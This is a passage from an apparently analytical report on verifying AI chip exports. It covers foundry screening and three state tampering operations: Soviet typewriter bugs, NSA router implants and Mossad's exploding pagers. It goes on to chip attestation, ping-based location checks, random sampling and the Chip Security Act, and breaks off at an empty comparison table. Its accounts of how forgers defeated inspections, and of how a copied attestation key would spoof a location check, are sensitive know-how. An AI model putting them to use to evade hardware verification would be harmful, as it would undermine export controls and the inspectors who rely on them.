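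A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule and left foundries fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is not restricted, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, TSMC could clear certain Chinese designs by checking their computing power and other technical characteristics. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report based on two people familiar with the matter, says TSMC can no longer do this for the affected customers and has halted their orders at 16 nanometers and below unless they get a US license. They can generally still order older 28- and 40-nanometer chips, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until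 the change.

TSMC now also looks more closely at a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes, including when the order comes through a subsidiary or intermediary in another country. A check of shareholders might have turned up Sophgo's link to Bitmain, but it would have revealed Huawei only if Huawei had been a shareholder. In 2025, CSIS described a case that would be harder to detect, in which an approved designer, tempted by the revenue, orders dies for Huawei under its own name. The designer's ownership records would be accurate, and a foundry that relied on the list of approved designers would have little reason to question the order.

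## Three state operations planned around inspection

Governments planned three operations in which they altered or built hardware that they expected the other side to examine. The Soviet Union bugged typewriters at US missions, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tampered with network equipment on its way to customers, and Israel sold the Lebanese group Hezbollah pagers that later exploded. By contrast, nobody has shown that a government planned the dummy servers or Huawei's front customer.

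These operations aimed at espionage and sabotage, so only some of this applies to disguised chips. In all three cases the device's owner was the victim and would have wanted to find what was hidden in it, whereas a holder of restricted AI chips wants the inspection to fail. A bug also has to send out its information, which gives searchers a signal to look for, but a disguised chip need not send anything. Still, a state could prepare to disguise chips in the same ways, by learning which tests the other side uses and designing for them in advance, opening goods in transit, and funding years of work whose cost a broker could never recover through sales.

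### Typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow

In 1984 the NSA discovered Soviet bugs in IBM Selectric typewriters. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the agency's declassified history of the case, counts 16 bugged machines, 13 at the embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The oldest had been sent to Moscow in October 1976, so the bugs went unnoticed for about eight years. The last machines arrived in early 1984. Each bug sensed the movements of the typing mechanism and transmitted them by radio to a nearby listening post, where the Soviets could work out most of the text. The Soviets used five generations of the bug.

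The design allowed for each of the methods American search teams used:

| Search method | Feature of the bug |
|---|---|
| Looking inside the machine | A housing that resembled a solid metal bar |
| Spectrum analyzers, which display radio signals | Bursts too short for the older analyzers, in the same band as Soviet television |
| Nonlinear detectors, which look for the harmonics that hidden electronics give off | A filter for those harmonics |
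| Visits by a search team | Remote control, so that the Soviets could switch the bug off |

Maneki concludes from the filter that the Soviets must have known about the nonlinear detectors. The filter alone is weak evidence, because ordinary transmitters often have one. But the four features together are hard to explain unless the designers knew how Americans searched. They are better evidence of adaptation than the acetone-resistant coating on counterfeit chips.

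The Americans had come close to finding the bugs in 1978, when they discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney but could not work out its purpose. A technician also examined typewriters that year, but assumed that any bug would draw power from the machine and so X-rayed only the motor and the starting parts. Maneki writes that the bugs then ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged, but also that the first bug to use the typewriter's power supply went to Moscow in November 1977. Perhaps the technician didn't examine that machine, or it was not yet in use.

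A warning from France finally led to a thorough search of equipment from the U.S. embassy in Moscow. French intelligence had found a bug in a teleprinter at the French embassy there in January 1983, according to Crypto Museum. NSA analysts studied the bug that summer and concluded that only the best-trained technicians were likely to find such a device by taking equipment apart. They decided not to search in Moscow. With President Reagan's approval, the agency replaced the U.S. embassy's electronic equipment in the spring of 1984. Most of the staff thought they were getting an upgrade. The agency shipped about 11 tons of the old equipment to the United States to be searched.

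About 25 people then X-rayed the equipment piece by piece and compared the images with those of unaltered machines. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning the engineers argued over whether they had found a bug, because some typewriters had a memory that could account for additional circuits. The number of circuits inside the metal bar convinced them that they had. The technician said that finding it after so many hours of looking at X-rays had been luck.

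The coil on the switch suggests that this was one of the newer bugs, which drew on the typewriter's power supply. If so, the Soviets had eliminated the bug's batteries, but the new design left a trace in one of the parts the Americans had X-rayed in 1978. Repeating those X-rays in 1982 might have been enough to find it, since an old test can become useful again when the other side changes its design.

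Starting with the most valuable targets also helped. The embassy needed 250 replacement typewriters, but the NSA could get only 50, so it replaced the ones in the most sensitive areas. Six of the 44 typewriters in the first shipment home had bugs, and inspectors later found seven more bugged typewriters in the embassy. If the 13 bugs had been spread at random over all 250 machines, about two would have been in the first shipment. Even in that shipment, three typewriters picked at random for a full X-ray would have included a bugged one only 36% of the time.

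Maneki thinks Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs had the typewriters. A skilled technician needed about half an hour for each. The FBI tried to find out when each machine had arrived and who had used it, but the State Department routinely destroyed such records every two years.

### Network equipment opened in transit

When the NSA shipped the replacements to Moscow, it assumed that the Soviets could open and reseal an ordinary package. It sealed the equipment in plastic bags that it believed nobody in the Soviet Union could copy. It also put microscopic markings on the crates' staples and light sensors in the trailers to record when anyone opened a door. As far as the agency knows, nobody interfered with the shipment.

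A quarter of a century later, the NSA was intercepting shipments of servers and routers. It took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants," repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the customer. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an internal article that became public in May 2014 with a book by the journalist Glenn Greenwald, describes these operations and calls them some of the most productive of the unit that ran them.

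One target was the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment. After several months, an implant in its new equipment contacted the NSA. The agency had expected access to Syria's internet backbone. It found that the mobile phone network also used the backbone, so it could collect records of who called whom and from where. NSA (2013), a slide from a management review, describes a second interception, of equipment for a network that carried classified internet phone calls. *Everybody Does It*, The Intercept's review of leaked intelligence documents, reports that the target had ordered this equipment from a manufacturer in China.

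The NSA did not have to forge anything, because the router came from the real manufacturer with its real serial number. A certificate of conformance would have been true when the manufacturer signed it, and an inspector who checked only for authenticity would have passed the router. An intact box is therefore weak evidence that its contents are unaltered, at least if a capable state had access to it in transit.

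This does not show that seals are useless. According to a photo caption in the NSA's article, the packages "are opened carefully," but the article does not describe their seals or say whether any customer noticed something wrong. The success of the 1984 shipment is also hard to interpret, because the Soviets may not have tried to open it.

A seal is also useful only if the recipient checks it. Maneki describes an NSA chemist who visited the USS Mount Whitney in 1984 and asked how the ship stored its secret keys. The custodian had taken all of them out of their tamper-proof canister, and said the plastic bags the canister came in were excellent for fish bait.

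One of the NSA's photographs showed a box from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Cisco's general counsel responded on May 13, 2014, that the company does not work with any government to weaken its products, and asked governments not to interfere with lawful deliveries. Scuiletti (2014) reported in *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance* that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama two days later.

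The company had less to offer customers who wanted to know whether their routers were affected. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* points out that the leaked document named no specific products or techniques, and advises customers to secure their networks and watch for unexpected traffic. This is sensible against an implant that has to contact whoever planted it, though the one in Syria apparently went months before doing so. The page also lists Cisco's safeguards, such as anti-counterfeiting chips and tamper-resistant packaging. An anti-counterfeiting chip may still authenticate a router after someone has added an implant.

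By March 2015 Cisco was shipping equipment to false addresses to hide from the NSA which customer each box was for (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Here the manufacturer hid the buyer from its own government, whereas Huawei's front customer is said to have hidden the real buyer from the manufacturer. False addresses make it harder to pick out the right box, but they fail if the agency learns about the order some other way. John Stewart, Cisco's security chief, acknowledged that some risk would remain. In a report carried by MacSurfer, he says a dedicated team that keeps trying for long enough becomes more likely to succeed at least once.

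### Pagers with an invented history

Hezbollah, an armed group and political party backed by Iran, switched to pagers because Israel could listen in on its mobile phones. On September 17, 2024, thousands of its pagers exploded across Lebanon and Syria. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had made them. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. Reuters' *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers* reports that the two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Two children were among the dead, according to CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*.

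Neither the pager, a new model called the AR-924, nor its battery pack existed on the market. A careful buyer who looked them up and found nothing might have become suspicious, so Mossad invented a history for both.

The operation used a real brand, Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company from which Hezbollah was already buying pagers. About three years before the attack, a former employee and her boss asked Gold Apollo's chairman, Hsu Ching-kuang, for a license. Hsu let them design their own products and sell them under the Gold Apollo name. He was not impressed by their AR-924 pager, but he put it on the company's website. Hsu says he knew nothing of the plot.

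Mossad set up front companies around the brand, including BAC Consulting in Hungary. A website for "Apollo Systems HK" carried pages about the pager and its battery from September 2023. Two online stores listed the battery, and people in forums discussed it as if they had used it. There were also YouTube advertisements and false testimonials. The Media Line's *Paging Hezbollah* (2026), about a documentary, adds that the network had its own engineers and a showroom.

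The sales offer came from a woman Hezbollah had dealt with before. The Washington Post (2024) and CBS News both report that she did not know about the operation. Hezbollah got a very low price, and CBS News reports that the first batch was free. The advertising was convincing enough to attract other buyers, but Mossad quoted them high prices and sent them nothing.

Much of the usual advice to buyers of electronic parts would have failed here. The brand was properly licensed, and if Hezbollah had asked Gold Apollo about the model, the company could truthfully have confirmed it. Comparing a pager with a reference unit would not have helped, because Mossad had made every AR-924. After the attack, Hsu said the pagers were entirely different from his own designs and contained a chip Gold Apollo does not use, according to NPR's *Tracking the exploding pagers used in apparent Israeli attack on Hezbollah*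 (2024). But a buyer would expect a licensee's new model to differ from Gold Apollo's own.

The invented history had gaps. Apollo Systems HK was not in Hong Kong's corporate records or at the address on the website. A forum user praised the battery's data sheet in April 2023, but the product pages Reuters found did not go online until five months later. If Hezbollah had asked someone with no link to it to order a few pagers, it would also have learned that nobody else could get them at a reasonable price. Unlike a forged certificate, which is a single document, an invented market has many parts that have to agree with each other.

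Hezbollah physically screened the pagers and found nothing. When they arrived in February 2024, it put them through airport security scanners, and none set off an alarm. Mossad had designed them to pass such a check. Israeli officials told The Washington Post they believed Hezbollah had also taken some apart and may have X-rayed them.

The pagers had one fault that users could notice, a battery that ran down faster than expected. The website had advertised 85 days on a charge. A battery expert who studied the design for Reuters said the pack was too heavy for the energy it held, which a scale and a discharge test could have shown. Hezbollah did not treat the fault as a security problem and was still handing out pagers hours before the attack.

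### Attacks on the inspection itself

Some people in Hezbollah did become suspicious. The Jerusalem Post's *Censorship of Mossad Hezbollah pager mission lifted, new details revealed* reports an interview with Yoav Gallant, Israel's defense minister at the time, that Israel's military censor held back until September 2026. Gallant says Israel killed a man after learning in the first week of August 2024 that he suspected the pagers, and then destroyed inspection equipment arriving in Lebanon. According to Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026), Israel hit other targets in the same strikes so that Hezbollah would not guess the reason.

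Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has said Israel learned in the third week of September that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for inspection. The pagers exploded on September 17, so Israel must have acted within days. Netanyahu puts the bombing of a scanner before the news about the three pagers, while The Media Line, citing Israel's Channel 12, puts it after. All of these accounts come from the Israeli side. But Netanyahu and Gallant agree on the main points, and they had little reason to protect each other's story because Netanyahu had dismissed Gallant.

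Officials told The Washington Post that the explosive was virtually undetectable even in a disassembled pager. Israel evidently did not want to rely on this once a specialized laboratory was involved. Whether Iran's inspectors would have found anything is unknown.

Commercial counterfeiters hide from inspectors or deceive them. A state can also kill inspectors or destroy their equipment. The NSA kept its 1984 search secret partly because the Soviets had poisoned or otherwise injured technicians who looked for bugs in other countries' embassies.

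### Preparation, numbers and discovery

| | Typewriters | Network equipment | Pagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Unknown, then improved over about eight years | Unknown | About two years of development before delivery |
| Units | 16 found | Unknown, two operations described | About 5,000 |
| Control of manufacture | None, altered on the way to the user | None, altered on the way to the user | Complete, under a licensed brand |
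| How it became known | An ally's warning, then full X-rays | A leaked document | The attack |

CBS News and The Washington Post date the start of the pager operation to 2022, but *Operasjon «Grim Beeper»* (Skille, 2026), an investigation by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, repeats a report that a Mossad officer first proposed it in 2018. Both can be right if four years passed between the proposal and development. The walkie-talkie operation took much longer. The Washington Post reports that Mossad began getting the devices into Lebanon in 2015 and used them to eavesdrop for nine years. Hezbollah eventually bought more than 16,000 of them.

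Control of manufacture probably explains most of the difference in numbers. Mossad could make thousands of identical pagers, while the other two states had to obtain someone else's product and alter each unit. The typewriter operation probably stayed small because few typewriters were worth bugging and each additional bug gave the Americans another chance to find one. Labor was not the main limit, since at half an hour each, one technician could have installed 16 bugs in eight hours.

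One advantage of altering a genuine product, though, was that it already had a real history. Mossad had to invent one, which left behind false companies and web pages that reporters could later trace.

There is no evidence that the victim's routine inspection found the alteration in any of the three operations. The NSA found one after it had a specific reason to search and could examine the equipment at home, with unaltered machines for comparison and no deadline set by the other side. Even so, it took the NSA 11 months after learning of the bug in French equipment to find the one in American equipment.

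### Operations that stayed secret

We know about these cases because something exposed them. Two might still be unknown if the French had not found their bug and no one had leaked the NSA's article. The pagers became public because they exploded. If Mossad had used them only to listen, as it did with the walkie-talkies for nine years, they might still be in use.

The public record therefore leaves out the operations that worked best. It probably also leaves out many that failed, because a government that finds a bug has good reasons to keep the discovery secret. Even with secret reports to draw on, US intelligence agencies wrote in a 2009 assessment, quoted by The Intercept, that they lacked the access and technology to detect such operations reliably, and that victims were unwilling to report them. Three known cases cannot show how often states attempt such operations or how often inspection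 stops them.

The Intercept's documents mention a few other operations. France's foreign intelligence service supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 it could reportedly read everything on them. Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up front companies by 2005 to get access to computer parts. The US agencies learned of the French operation from a source with indirect access and of the German one from the Germans. Neither the French nor the German agency commented.

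Public reports can also describe operations that never happened. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put malicious chips on circuit boards sold by Super Micro, whose servers later figured in the smuggling case. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied it, and two of the article's named sources said they doubted its conclusions. Bloomberg stood by the story. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, told The Intercept he was puzzled that so few attacks on firmware, the software built into hardware, had come to light. He suggested that either the industry is bad at detecting them or attackers use them only against a few carefully chosen targets.

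## How an AI chip can be authenticated

To authenticate an AI chip, an inspector must verify that it is the registered device its owner says it is, that nobody has altered it, and that it is where its owner declared. The stickers on the dummy servers addressed only the first point, and a forger can move them. No existing check covers all three points, so most proposals combine several checks.

| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
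|---|---|---|
| Serial number and registry | A chip with this number exists and has a declared owner | Whether the number belongs to the machine that carries it |
| Physical inspection | A machine that looks and performs as it should is in the building that day | Hidden changes, and where the machine is between visits |
| Tamper-evident seal | Nobody has opened the enclosure without leaving a trace | Whether the contents were genuine when someone sealed them |
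| Attestation | Whatever answered holds the chip's secret key | Where the key is, and whether it is still only in the chip |
| Message delay | The key is within a certain distance of a server | Where it is within that distance |
| Random sample | False chips probably make up less than a certain share of the fleet | Chips that nobody declared |

### A registry of chips

AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, as saying that BIS, the US export-control agency, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the initial export. Part of the difficulty is that a chip may pass through several sellers before it reaches its user. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote a study of location checks at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI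 Chips?* that these can include a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller.

A central registry would record each chip at the factory and every later change of owner or location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining such a registry with remote location checks. An official could then look up which chips a data center should contain, and would have reason to investigate if one of them turned up elsewhere.

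The entries in a chip registry come from the chips' owners. Super Micro's customer could have registered every server in its own name, at its own address, and left the entries unchanged after the servers went to China. Like a registry of ordinary parts, a chip registry needs something inside each chip that an inspector can match to its entry.

### Inspections and seals

The CSET study compared five ways to check where a chip is: physical inspection, mail-in inspection, video inspection, inventory software and geolocation. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and one kind of geolocation, which times messages to and from the chip, met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough. Video inspection, for example, can be defeated by staging like that alleged at the warehouses, which produced photos and videos for an auditor.

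Inspectors of AI chips can get authentic samples more easily than buyers of obsolete military parts can, because most AI chips are still in production or only recently out of it. The inspectors can then compare a suspect chip with an authentic one in X-ray images and performance tests.

Inspectors also have to travel, and BIS has few of them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources extremely constrained. The owner can move the chips between visits.

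A tamper-evident seal can help an inspector tell whether anyone has opened a server between visits. The inspector puts a seal with a unique pattern on the server, photographs it, and compares it with the photograph at the next visit. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the server, provided the seal is hard to copy and the inspector looks closely. The inspector has to test the server before sealing it, because a seal can't show that the server was genuine to begin with. Data centers open servers for repairs all the time, so someone has to witness each repair and apply a new seal. Otherwise, broken seals become so common that they are no longer evidence of tampering.

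*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger version, in which an enclosure surrounds the AI chip and a small secure processor that both sides trust. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the chip could destroy itself. The design is one of the proposals known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. By the paper's estimate, development would take one to two years, and mass production and fitting the enclosures to existing chips would take another year. That is faster than designing a new AI chip, but nobody could use the enclosures until late 2028 even if work began now.

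### One attestation, step by step

Nvidia builds a secret key into its recent data-center processors. It introduced its current system with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, so that customers could rent processors without exposing their data to the data center's operator. Nvidia has published few details of how the system works, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the exchanges between an H100 and its driver, the software that the host computer uses to control it.

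The factory burns a device identity key into fuses on the die. The key is unique and permanent, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key, and the certificate identifies the device as a genuine Nvidia processor. Each time the chip starts, it combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different attestation key.

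The verifier, a program run by whoever wants to check the chip, can then proceed as follows:

1. It sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before. The chip has to include this number in its report, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, so a recording of an earlier report will not pass.
2. The chip adds data about its own state and signs the report with the attestation key.
3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that connects the attestation key to Nvidia. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, Nvidia signs the one for the device identity key, and so on up to a root certificate that Nvidia signs for itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because whoever controls the host computer could otherwise supply a complete chain of false ones. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the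 certificates. If the chain is valid, the verifier uses the attestation certificate to check the signature on the report.
4. The verifier compares the measured firmware with what Nvidia released. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes it. Nvidia publishes signed lists of the correct hashes, and a single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

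Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results the verifier receives, including whether the random number matched, whether each certificate was valid, and whether the chip's debugging functions were on. The verifier also receives the chip's model and an identifier that an inspector could look up in a registry.

This check would have exposed the dummy servers at once. A replica with the right sticker has no key, so it can't produce a valid signature. An older Nvidia processor substituted for a newer one might have a valid key, but its certificates would not match the chip listed in the registry. A single genuine chip can't stand in for several missing ones, because each chip has a different key.

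### What a valid signature leaves open

The measurements cover the chip's own firmware but not all the software that controls it. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a discussion on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that the firmware check still passed after they modified part of the driver on the host computer. The reply was that Nvidia's attestation does not check that part directly. This does not weaken the evidence that the chip is genuine, but a program on the host that reports the chip's location or what it is computing needs a separate check, because the owner could have changed the program.

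The verifier also has to trust Nvidia, which creates the keys, signs the certificates and publishes the correct hashes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this dependence and adds that Nvidia's attestation does not show where a machine is. The paper proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in how quickly its individual processors access memory. This method needs no key from the manufacturer and works on an ordinary consumer card. It relies less on the manufacturer's honesty, but its security depends on how hard the timing pattern is to reproduce.

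A more serious limitation is that a signature does not prove the key is still inside the chip, because anyone who holds the key can sign with it. Nvidia designed its system to withstand an attacker who controls the host computer, replaces firmware or removes the processor from the machine. According to Gu and colleagues, the system's scope excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside, which they consider difficult and likely to ruin the chip. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers defeated attestation on Intel and AMD processors. Both companies replied that their designs were not meant to resist such physical attacks.

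That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents processors from a large cloud company, because the cloud company has little to gain from taking them apart. It is much less reasonable for export controls, where the person with physical access may be trying to deceive the inspector.

### Distance from a delay

A signature can also help locate a chip if the verifier measures how long it takes to arrive. The method is called ping-based or delay-based location verification. A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes t milliseconds, the message has traveled at most 200t km in total, and the distance d between server and chip is at most half that:

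d ≤ 100t km.

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. It may be much closer, because real cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute the signature. If signing took 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be within 600 km. But the server can subtract the signing time only if it is sure the chip could not have signed faster.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer, because the chip can't sign a random number before receiving it. This is the main advantage of delay-based checks over GPS. IAPS concluded that they are much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough to be useful for export controls.

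The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes that the whole route is ordinary fiber. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would conclude only that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip is within 1,500 km.

This check works better the farther the server is from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China, even by the cautious calculation. Bangkok is only a little over 800 km from the nearest part of China, so a chip would have to answer a server there within about 8 milliseconds, or 5.5 by the cautious calculation, to show that it is outside the country. In Hanoi, which is much closer to the border, the limit would be a millisecond or two, and ordinary network delays alone could take that long.

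A slow answer proves very little, because a chip that takes 60 milliseconds to respond could be 6,000 km away or in the same city on a congested network. An inspector can repeat the measurement and use the fastest answer, since a single fast answer is enough to limit how far away the chip can be. If all the answers are slow, the chip needs investigating, but its owner may not have moved it. Feldgoise likewise told Tavenner that location checks help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive.

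The circle on the map shows where the chip's key is, which may not be where the chip is. If someone copied the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could sign the challenge within 10 milliseconds while the chip was in Shenzhen. The server could not detect this, and measuring the delay more precisely would only locate the copy more precisely. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls preventing extraction of the key the main security issue in location checks.

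CSET also compared the methods' costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages. The simulations had to assume how often smugglers would defeat each method, and there is hardly any evidence about that. Feldgoise said the timing method had serious limitations and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious chips.

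### Random inspection of a declared fleet

Physical inspection is expensive, but an inspector doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are false, meaning that 1,000 are missing or are something else. The sampling formula for mixed lots of parts gives 300 random draws a 95% chance of finding at least one false chip. The same 300 draws would be enough for a fleet of a million, because the number needed depends on the share of false chips, not the size of the fleet. If only 0.1% were false, the inspector would need about 3,000 draws.

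AI chips come in servers, often eight to a machine. Testing all eight saves time, but for the same number of chips tested, it is less likely to catch fakes that fill whole servers, as they allegedly did in Super Micro's case. Testing every chip in 38 servers covers 304 chips, but if 1% of the servers are dummies, the chance of picking one is only 32%. For a 95% chance, the inspector has to test chips in 300 servers.

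The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks the sample, which did not happen in the VisionTech and L-3 cases. In a data center, the inspector should draw the numbers after arriving and test those chips before anyone has time to replace them.

It also assumes that a false chip can't pass the test. If it can, testing all 100,000 will find nothing.

A clean result makes it unlikely that more than 1% of the fleet is false, but almost 1,000 chips could still be missing, worth about $30 million at $30,000 each. The result also covers only the chips on the operator's list. Finding an undeclared data center requires other evidence, such as electricity use or the manufacturer's sales records.

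Attestation and random inspection complement each other. Software can challenge all 100,000 chips every day at little cost, but the results are reliable only if the keys are still inside the chips. An inspector can examine 300 of those chips in person for signs of tampering and check that the chip answering the challenge is the one being examined.

### What Nvidia offers

Nvidia already offers most of the parts of such a system. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software for data centers, which is now generally available as Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, the software is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. The customer installs a small open-source program on each machine, which sends data on temperature, power use, faults and configuration to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's servers also verify attestations, daily or on request, and return a pass or a fail.

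The software can give a rough idea of a chip's location. In The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, an Nvidia official says the chip communicates with Nvidia's servers, and compares the location accuracy to that of other internet services. That may be enough to identify the country if the operator is honest, but ordinary internet location methods are easy to fool, and the official did not promise a firm limit on distance.

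Fleet Intelligence attests only the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor Hopper processors but does not attest them, although work on the H100 shows that the hardware supports attestation. Nvidia was examining options for older chips when it announced the software. For now, the software cannot attest Hopper boards such as the H200s that federal agents seized in New Jersey, even if their owners want it to.

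The service is optional, and Nvidia says it only reads data and cannot change how a processor works. It should help an honest operator notice that chips have disappeared. But a buyer who has already diverted chips can decline to install it, and officials can conclude nothing from that as long as honest customers are also free to decline.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, backed a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says that the Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made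 the effort more urgent.

The bill is not yet law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), a July news item, reported that senators planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In mid-November it was still one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate version. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text in December. On December 3, senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how its chips may have reached China, and how many, which is the subject of *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026).

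The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. That seems achievable for simple methods. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, sets out a menu of checks that regulators could introduce in about that time. But the bill does not require any particular one. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists the options:

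- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that it still has secure control of all the chips;
- location checks by timed messages to a trusted server;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Department accepts.

These differ greatly in strength. Certification could work for an American cloud company that runs its own data center abroad, but it is still a signed statement by an interested party. An on-site audit could be rigorous, or it could be staged, as the count at Super Micro's customer allegedly was. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules.

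### Objections from industry and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, says Foster recalled the company's representatives responding, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

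There is other evidence that a basic version is feasible. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that prototypes run on H100s and that Nvidia called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop." Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The association has a stronger case when it calls the method untested. A prototype on a few machines whose owners cooperate can show that the timing works, but not that the method will withstand owners who want to defeat it.

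Nvidia's public objection is mainly about security. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. The company says its processors contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favors free markets, makes a related criticism in its subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface." It also says that attaching the bill to the defense bill inhibits debate.

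The Chinese government has objected on similar grounds. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a processor designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to the American calls for tracking. The regulator did not publish evidence of a backdoor.

In a location check, a chip signs a random number, which reveals roughly how far away it is but gives the server no control over it. Some supporters of tracking want more than location checks. Foster's 2025 proposal included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, and Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate an advanced processor. A Chinese buyer can therefore reasonably worry that a system for locating chips will later be used to switch them off, even if the current bill does not require that.

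Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may prefer chips that the US government can't trace. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips would preserve global trust in American technology, and whether they can replace enforcement by institutions. They probably can't replace enforcement, because someone still has to investigate the chips that respond late or not at all.

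### Verification between governments

Under export controls, a government checks chips that its own companies designed. Under an international agreement to limit AI computing, each government would also have to check the other's chips, including ones it had no part in making. American inspectors could not rely on Huawei's own certificate for a Huawei processor, and Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with Nvidia's certificates.

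*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, one of which uses security features inside the chips. This layer could reveal the most about what the chips are computing, for example by having them keep logs that inspectors analyze confidentially. It would work only if the chips had these features, and if the features were unusually secure and used in particular ways. The paper says that there are unsolved technical problems, that untrusted suppliers are a severe security challenge, and that governments may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

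The FlexHEG enclosure avoids some of this by placing the trusted component, a small secure processor, beside the AI chip, where both governments could in principle help design it and inspect it before installation. The processor is easier to examine than an AI chip with tens of billions of transistors. But both sides would still have to agree on who makes it and confirm that the processors installed are the same as the ones they examined.

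## What the cases predict when a state is the forger

A government might lie about its AI chips because it has agreed to limit them, or because another country refuses to sell it more. No public case shows a state deceiving inspectors of AI chips, so any prediction has to draw on cases where the forgers had other aims. The table compares ten cases, three of which (Super Micro's customer, the Sandkyan labels and Sophgo) rest wholly or partly on accusations.

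| Case | Check the other side relied on | How the forger met it | Known cost | Time undetected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
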